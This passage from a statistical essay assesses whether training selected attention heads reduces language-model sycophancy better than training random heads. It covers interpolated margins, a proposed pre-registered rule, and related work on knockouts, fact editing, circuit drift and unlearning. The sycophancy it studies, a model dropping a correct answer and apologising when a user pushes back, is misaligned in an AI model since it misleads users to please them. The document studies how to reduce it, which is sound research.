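| Top 16 | 55.24 | 69.00 | 48.77 | 44.41 |
| Top 32 | 70.23 | 76.77 | 48.18 | 45.38 |
| Top 48 | 70.16 | 83.01 | 47.79 | 46.52 |
| Top 64 | 71.92 | 86.72 | 46.99 | 47.55 |
| 64 random, mean | 60.11 | 74.05 | 49.49 | 45.90 |

The random heads' scores for confidence and truthfulness both lie between those of the top 16 and the top 32. Assuming a straight line between the two,

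equivalent K = 16 + 16 × (random − top 16) / (top 32 − top 16)

On truthfulness, it would take 16 + 16 × (74.05 − 69.00) / (76.77 − 69.00), or about 26, selected heads to match 64 random ones. On confidence, it would take about 21. Selection therefore reduced the number of heads needed by a factor of 2.4 to 3, and the number of parameters from 168 million to between 56 and 69 million.

The estimate is quite uncertain. Moving the random average by one standard error in either direction gives a truthfulness equivalent of 22 to 31 heads. Each selected score also comes from a single reported value, so interpolating between them could be inaccurate. The result also depends on the measure. For accuracy after the challenge, 64 random heads were equivalent to 39 selected ones, so selection reduced the number of heads needed by a factor of only 1.6.

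Confidence leveled off at 32 heads, but truthfulness rose another ten points between 32 and 64, although Chen and colleagues say that both leveled off. If truthfulness had stopped rising at 32, the selected heads' lead over 64 random ones would have been 2.7 points instead of 12.7. Most of the published truthfulness margin therefore comes from heads ranked 33rd to 64th in importance by path patching.

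The reverse conversion, how many random heads would match the top 64, isn't possible, because the random arm has only one size.

### Where the random heads did better

Accuracy before the challenge was 48.96% for the untrained model, 49.49% after training random heads, and 46.99% after training the selected ones. Training random heads therefore slightly improved the model's first answers, while training the selected heads made them worse.

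The random heads' 2.5-point advantage on this measure is the most clear-cut difference in the comparison, though it is much smaller than the 12-point margins. The random runs hardly varied (SD 0.36), so the test against individual random sets gives a *t* of 6.3. Seed variation in the selected arm could account for some of the difference. But an unlucky run is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy also fell steadily as Chen and colleagues trained more of the top heads, from 48.77% with 16 to 46.99% with 64.

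The loss also affects how to interpret the truthfulness margin, because the selected arm had fewer correct answers to keep. The model with the selected heads tuned gave a correct answer and kept it on 40.7% of all questions (0.4699 × 0.8672), compared with about 36.6% for the model with random heads tuned. By this measure, the margin shrinks from 12.7 points to 4.1, and the gain recovered rises to 87%.

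On accuracy after the challenge, which also counts corrected mistakes, the selected heads led by 1.65 points. Testing against the average random set gives a *t* of 2.6 and a p-value of 0.03, but testing against individual random sets gives a *t* of 1.0 and a p-value of 0.18, so nearly one random set in five should do as well.

The random arm has no published scores for general benchmarks or KL divergence, so there is no margin to test. Chen and colleagues argue for pinpoint tuning mainly because it protects the model's other abilities, but they report no random-head control for that claim.

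### Are random heads unstable?

Chen and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They call the SD of 7.37 for confidence relatively high and conclude that random heads "lead to unstable performance", whereas correctly pinpointed heads improve the model consistently.

This makes some sense, because a developer who trains one random set doesn't know whether it will be a good one. Scores could differ by 15 points or more between sets. Ranking the heads removes that risk if the ranking is reliable.

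But the figures don't show that the selected heads are more consistent, because Chen and colleagues report no SD for them. Even if they had trained the selected heads five times, comparing the two SDs would be unfair, since the random runs differ in their heads as well as their seeds. A fair test of stability would require training one random set and the selected set many times each, because SDs from small samples are very imprecise. With five runs per arm, one SD has to be about 2.5 times the other before the difference is significant at the one-sided 5% level. The random arm's true SD for confidence could plausibly be anything from 4.4 to 21 points.

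"Unstable" also makes the random heads sound less dependable than they were. Truthfulness rose from 18.9% before training to at least 65.6% in all five runs, although the size of the improvement varied.

### A rule to fix in advance

The field has no agreed threshold for the margin. The closest is a proposal by Bouthillier and colleagues, who suggest calling method A better than method B if A wins at least 75% of paired runs and the result is unlikely to be noise, though they leave the exact percentage to each research community. For two arms with equal, normally distributed variation, 75% corresponds to a margin of 0.95 SDs, which would be 4.5 points on truthfulness using the random arm's SD. This standard is fairly lenient for the selection of heads, because a random set would still win one time in four.

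Without a shared standard, researchers can pick whichever test favors their method after seeing the results. The 2024 data show how much freedom that gives them. On truthfulness, the same runs support p-values of 0.002, 0.035 and 0.17, depending on the claim and the test. The remedy is to write down four decisions before training the test runs:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | the selected heads beat nearly any layer-matched random set |
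| Main measure | truthfulness, as long as accuracy before the challenge and the correction rate are no more than one point lower than with random heads |
| Number of draws | 19, with one run each, and five runs on the selected heads |
| Smallest margin worth having | five points over the random average |

To pass, the selection must beat all 19 random sets, and the lower end of the one-sided 95% interval for the margin must be above five points. The second condition is needed because, if the random sets barely vary, the selected heads could beat all 19 by only half a point, which would be statistically convincing but useless in practice.

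Five points is an example. The smallest worthwhile margin should depend on how much compute the selection takes and what else could achieve the same improvement. If training 30 more random heads would add five points and the memory is available, a five-point margin doesn't justify a search that takes a lot of compute. For a developer who has to keep the number of trained parameters low, even a three-point margin might justify it. A pilot with four or five random sets gives a first estimate of *s*, which can be used to check whether 19 draws are enough to detect the chosen margin. The pilot sets shouldn't count toward the final result if they were also used to tune the learning rate.

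In retrospect, the 2024 experiment meets only part of this rule. Its truthfulness margin has a lower limit of 8.2 points, or about 6.5 if the selected run had a seed SD of two points, so it exceeds the five-point threshold. But the experiment had too few draws, and the selected heads' 2.5-point deficit in accuracy before the challenge would have failed the condition on side effects.

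## What a win or a tie against random components means

A random-head control tests whether the selected heads are good ones to train. It does not test whether they play a causal role in the original model's sycophancy, and the two answers can differ.

Suppose a model apologizes whenever the outputs of two heads add up to more than 1. After the user objects, head A outputs 2 and head B outputs 0. Disabling A stops the apologies and disabling B changes nothing, so only A has a causal role. But training can stop the apologies by lowering either A's output to 0 or B's to −2, so a control that trained B would tie with a selected arm that trained A.

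A head with a large causal role can still be a bad one to train. If head A also carries the user's instructions to later layers, training it could make the model worse at following them.

### What a knockout shows

In their August 2026 rerun of pinpoint tuning, Mytsyk and colleagues compared selected and random heads only in the knockout. The sycophantic fraction, which is higher the more the model leans toward the user's wrong answer, was 0.43 with the selected heads knocked out and 0.59 with random heads knocked out. They conclude that the ranking finds heads that carry the behavior rather than heads that matter for everything.

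The gap supports that conclusion, but the paper uses only one random set and doesn't report the fraction for the intact model. Without that baseline, the gap could mean that disabling the selected heads reduced sycophancy, that disabling the random heads increased it, or both.

The knockout also doesn't measure the effects of training. Tuning the selected heads raised accuracy under user pressure from 77% to 96%, but none of the study's 26 fine-tuning runs trained random heads. Twelve varied the reward in the team's own reinforcement-learning method, eight applied it to other models, three tested published methods, and three tested alternative rewards.

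A random arm would have helped to explain why the pinpoint-tuned model lost accuracy with a different prompt format, both without user pressure and with it (from 73% to 61%). Mytsyk and colleagues attribute the loss to tuning only 32 heads on a single format, since the model with add-ons in every head didn't have this problem. But those two models differ in which heads were trained as well as how many. The small number would be the likely cause if tuning 32 random heads led to the same loss, while the problem would lie with the selected heads if it didn't.

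Even as evidence of a causal role, a knockout has limits. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks such as arithmetic and calculating with clock times. The study asked four questions about a head:

- Does removing it damage the task?
- Can a simple classifier read the task from its output?
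- Does restoring its output repair the damage?
- Does moving its output into another prompt carry the task along?

Several heads passed the first three tests, but none passed all four. In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring one head's output repaired 82% of the damage to clock calculations. Moving that output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt made the addition answer more likely, but a control in which both prompts asked for the same calculation shifted the scores slightly more. The head therefore seems to carry general context rather than the operation itself. The transfer test covered only about half of the model-task combinations.

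Another Qwen head looked important for arithmetic, but it mainly helped the model produce its answer, and the damage from removing it wasn't specific to arithmetic. A sycophancy head could similarly help produce the word "Apologies" without affecting whether the model gives in. This is a real risk for pinpoint tuning, which ranks heads using only the first word of the reply. Quirke trained none of the heads, so the study doesn't show how any of these properties relates to trainability.

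### The earlier argument about editing facts

The same question came up earlier in research on changing the facts a model has learned. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where the model seems to store it. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts it knew.

They used causal tracing to locate a fact. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", which made the correct answer unlikely. Then they restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighboring layers and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. A strong recovery suggests that those layers hold information about the fact.

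The edits used ROME, a method that changes one matrix in one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer. If tracing found the best places to edit, edits should work better where the tracing effect is stronger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

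The 94.7% figure probably overstates the importance of layer choice. Edits achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the much worse results at the last layer. Success rates that high also leave little variation for tracing to predict. Almost any layer works, regardless of where tracing locates the fact, so the result resembles a tie with random components. Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other models and editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning.

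Tracing became more informative when the editing task resembled it, with the noise kept in the prompt and the model trained to give the correct answer anyway. Edits then worked better where tracing found a stronger effect, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

Hase and colleagues also point out that a successful edit at a localized site doesn't show that the site was necessary or the best choice, because the same edit might work elsewhere. A random arm tests that possibility for fine-tuning by training randomly chosen components instead.

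### Circuits against random components

In *Navigating by Old Maps* (May 2026), Hang Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind pinpoint tuning, made this comparison with training. They used circuit discovery, a search for the smallest network of components that reproduces a model's behavior on a task. The method replaces the signal along a connection between two components and keeps the connection if the output changes enough.

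A component in this study is a single matrix, such as one head's query matrix or one of an MLP block's matrices. The study compared three ways of training Mistral-7B: training everything, training 800 selected components, and training 800 random components with the same ratio of attention to MLP matrices. If each of the model's 1,024 heads counts as four matrices and each of its 32 MLP blocks as two, 800 components are about 19% of the total, so a random set would include about 19% of the selected components.

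Each run trained the model on a target task and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions used to represent the abilities the model should keep. On arithmetic, training only the selected components and training only random ones both beat full fine-tuning, and the selected components had no substantial advantage. Hang Chen and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters helped by making the task easier to optimize.

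The tie on arithmetic accuracy looks solid within this setup. Across nine set sizes, from 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy averaged 73.7% with the selected components and 73.4% with the random ones.

The tie on OpenBookQA is much less informative. The averages were 25.3% and 25.0%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Neither arm had any measurable ability left on this test, so the comparison can't show whether selection protects other abilities.

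There are other reasons for caution. The paper gives a single learning rate of 0.00001 and doesn't describe a separate search for each arm. It also reports that accuracy on the target task never rose above its starting level, but one table lists a 33-point gain for arithmetic under full fine-tuning.

### Larger circuits

Hang Chen and colleagues report that selected components did beat random ones when the circuits were larger, at about 3,000 to 3,500 components. They reason that a larger circuit also includes components that matter little before training but will matter after it.

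The evidence for this win is weak. The selected arm led on arithmetic by at most three points, while its accuracy varied by five points across the nine sizes. By the paper's count, circuits of this size cover nearly 80% of the components, so a random set would also include nearly 80% of the selected ones. The researchers call any claim about localization tenuous at this size because the training is close to full fine-tuning.

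### Unlearning knowledge and skills

Many earlier papers reported that selected components clearly beat random ones, especially for editing facts and for unlearning (training a model to lose an ability). Hang Chen and colleagues thought those studies succeeded because they dealt with factual knowledge, which depends mostly on MLP blocks. Skills that depend on attention heads might behave differently.

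To test this, they trained Mistral-7B to unlearn either WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, or induction, the skill of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In the table, forgetting is the share of questions on the unlearned task that the model gets wrong, and retained accuracy is its score on OpenBookQA. The last two columns show how far the circuit moved during training.

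| Task and arm | Forgetting (%) | Retained accuracy (%) | Attention movement | MLP movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, full fine-tuning | 68.5 | 46.7 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Biology, random components | 71.6 | 44.1 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Biology, selected components | 73.6 | 45.7 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction, full fine-tuning | 87.3 | 32.4 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction, random components | 95.2 | 35.9 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
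| Induction, selected components | 95.5 | 36.7 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

On biology, the selected components led the random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retained accuracy. On induction, they led by 0.3 and 0.8. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the table doesn't include the spread between runs, and a two-point lead is small. On biology, full fine-tuning also retained more accuracy than fine-tuning either the selected or the random components.

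Accuracy on induction could swing widely during training. In a separate experiment without OpenBookQA, the researchers tracked it over ten passes through the data. The selected components trailed the random ones by 13 points after five passes, led by 34 after seven, and trailed by three at the end (89% to 92%). A comparison at a single checkpoint could therefore have favored either the selected or the random components.

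### Why a circuit might go out of date

Hang Chen and colleagues attribute the ties to circuits moving during training. If localization freezes components that would have become important later in training, the model ends up with a worse solution.

They measured the movement by adding up the changes in the effect of every connection:

circuit distance = sum over connections of |effect after training − effect before training|

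During full fine-tuning, the attention part of the circuit moved by 1.65 for induction and 1.54 for reversing lists, but by only 1.15 and 1.20 for two sets of factual questions. The MLP part moved less, by 0.74 to 0.84 for the two skills and 0.41 to 0.46 for the factual questions. Circuits moved even when the model had answered every training example correctly from the start.

The comparison between skills and facts is more convincing than the one between attention and MLP blocks. The distance is a sum over matrices, and the model has far more attention matrices than MLP matrices, so the attention total may be larger partly because it has more terms.

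A more direct test supports the explanation. The researchers fully fine-tuned a model on arithmetic, found its new circuit, and then trained only that circuit's components in the original model. This worked better than training the original circuit, both on arithmetic and on OpenBookQA. The method isn't practical, though, because it requires the full training run that localization is supposed to replace.

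If the explanation holds for sycophancy, pinpoint tuning should be especially vulnerable, because it trains only attention heads. Yet its selected heads beat random ones by more than 12 points on truthfulness. The difference in budget may be why. Pinpoint tuning trains 4% of the heads in Llama-2-13B, so a random set contains few useful ones, while a random 19% of components may contain enough useful ones. The ranking methods, models and tasks also differ, so this is only a guess.

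### Predicting which components will matter

Three of the same researchers then tried to predict the later circuit without running the full training. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, first train the model very lightly, using 1% of the examples and 1% of the normal learning rate. This shows the direction in which the weights start to move. They then estimate how each component's effect would change if the weights kept moving that way:

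predicted effect ≈ present effect + ½ × (*S*₀ + *S*ₖ) × *K* × Δθ

Here Δθ is the weight change from the short run, and *K* is the factor by which the method extends it. *S*₀ is the rate at which the component's effect changes with the weights at the start, and *S*ₖ is the same rate at the extended position. The method averages the two rates, as you might estimate how far a car travels from its speeds at the start and end of a trip. It does this for ten values of *K* and averages the resulting estimates.

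The researchers used the predictions in two ways. In the first version, they trained the top 20% of individual weights and froze the rest. In the second, they put LoRA adapters on every matrix and gave the more important matrices higher ranks. The random arm chose weights at random in the first version and shuffled the ranks in the second. The table shows accuracy for Mistral-7B.

| Accuracy (%) | Logic, chosen weights | Arithmetic, chosen weights | Logic, LoRA ranks | Arithmetic, LoRA ranks |
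|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.27 | 15.66 | 99.73 | 71.83 |
| Random | 88.31 | 43.77 | 99.64 | 76.41 |
| Ranking from the original model | 87.49 | 55.83 | 99.75 | 83.52 |
| Ranking after the short run | 92.76 | 87.16 | 99.96 | 99.60 |
| Predicted ranking | 98.51 | 98.79 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

On arithmetic, the predicted ranking beat random selection by 55 points with chosen weights and by 24 with LoRA ranks. The ranking from the original model also beat random selection, by 12 and 7 points respectively. The same research group had found a tie on arithmetic a few months earlier, using a different ranking method, budget and training objective. On logic, the ranking from the original model did no better than random selection, and on language understanding all arms were within about two points of each other.

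The size of the arithmetic margins probably depends on the training settings. All arms used a learning rate of 0.00001 for three passes through the data. The arithmetic questions have seven options, so full fine-tuning, at 15.66%, did little better than guessing and had probably barely learned the task. Random weights may also have needed a higher learning rate, as sparse random masks did in earlier work. The 55-point margin shows that the predicted weights learn much faster at these settings, but random weights might catch up with better ones. The random arm also has no published spread.

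In the LoRA version, every matrix receives some trainable parameters, so the random arm tests how to divide a budget among components. It doesn't show what happens when most components stay frozen, as in pinpoint tuning.

This experiment also separates a component's causal role from its trainability. For the highest-ranked components, the effect in the original model was at least ten times smaller than the predicted change, so the best ranking depended little on what those components were already doing.

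It is less clear that the method works by finding the later circuit. On four other tasks, the researchers compared the top 50 components in each ranking with the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned model. On average, the original ranking and the ranking after the short run each shared 21% of them, and the predicted ranking shared 31%. Yet the ranking after the short run led to much higher arithmetic accuracy than the original ranking. The overlap and accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. But the rankings may work because they find weights that respond quickly to the training data, whether or not those weights belong to the final circuit.

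A sycophancy experiment could add an arm that ranks the heads after a short run on 1% of the challenge dialogues. Comparing this arm with path patching and random heads would show whether a forward-looking ranking also helps against sycophancy.

### What a tie leaves open

A tie requires an interval for the margin that excludes every difference large enough to matter. A statistically nonsignificant difference isn't enough, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a real margin. If five points is the smallest margin that matters, a one-point lead is a tie when its 90% interval runs from −2 to 4, but inconclusive when the interval runs from −7 to 9.

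Even a well-established tie doesn't show that the selected heads play no part in sycophancy. The random heads may have learned to counteract them, as head B counteracted head A. An experimenter can check this by disabling the selected heads after training the random ones. If the model is then less likely to apologize, the selected heads were still pushing it to apologize, and the random heads were offsetting them.

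Arms can also tie because the task is too easy. In the SmolLM3 experiment, only 3% of answers still flipped after pinpoint tuning. If random heads had reached 4%, the test would have had little room to show an advantage for selection. Training fewer heads or using fewer dialogues could reveal a difference.

A tie is also evidence only about the ranking method tested. When Hang Chen and colleagues compared three ways of finding circuits on a pronoun task, accuracy after training ranged from 84% to 91%. Another method might have beaten random components where the tested one tied.

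### What a win leaves open

A win shows that the selected heads train better than random ones under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that they are specific to sycophancy, because they might be easy to train for any task. For example, heads with a strong influence on the output could learn many tasks quickly.

Training heads chosen for another behavior tests this. In LoFiT, a task's own heads did better than heads chosen for another task on two of three tasks. A full test works in both directions, training each set of heads for each behavior. The numbers below are invented to show why both directions matter.

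| Lead over random heads (points) | Trained against sycophancy | Trained for the other behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy heads | 12 | 10 |
| The other behavior's heads | 3 | 11 |

The sycophancy heads lead by almost as much on the other behavior as on sycophancy, so most of their advantage comes from being easy to train. The sycophancy results alone would make them seem specific, because they lead by 12 points there and the other heads lead by only 3. The case for specificity would be much stronger if their lead on the other behavior were close to zero.

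Beating random sets shows that the selected heads are better to train than an ordinary choice, but much better choices may still exist. In the follow-up experiment with chosen weights, the original ranking beat random selection on arithmetic by 12 points but was 43 points behind the predicted ranking.

The selected heads could also win because training made the model ignore objections altogether, which the correction rate would reveal.

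### Claims that each result permits

The next table combines the results on sycophancy and side effects. It assumes that the arms had equal budgets and separate learning-rate searches, and that the experimenter compared side effects at the same level of sycophancy.

| Selected heads against random heads | Fewer side effects | Equal side effects | More side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Win on sycophancy** | The selection reduces sycophancy further and does less damage. | The selection reduces sycophancy further but doesn't protect other abilities. | The selection reduces sycophancy further, at a higher cost. |
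| **Tie on sycophancy** | Random heads are enough to reduce sycophancy, but the selection protects other abilities. | The selection has no demonstrated benefit at this budget. | Random heads are the better choice. |
| **Loss on sycophancy** | The selection does less damage but reduces sycophancy less. | The ranking picks heads that train worse than ordinary ones. | The selection is worse on both counts. |

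If side effects weren't measured in the random arm, only the result on sycophancy can support a claim.

Stronger claims about the heads require additional evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy depends on these heads in the original model | a knockout that reduces sycophancy from the intact model's level, and by more than knockouts of several random sets |
| These particular heads train better, beyond being in good layers | a win over layer-matched random heads |
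| The heads are specific to sycophancy | a win over heads chosen for another behavior, and little or no lead over random heads when trained for that behavior |
| Reducing sycophancy requires training these heads | failure of other heads even with larger budgets and well-tuned learning rates |
| These are the best heads to train | comparisons with other ranking methods as well as random sets, and even then only "the best found so far" |
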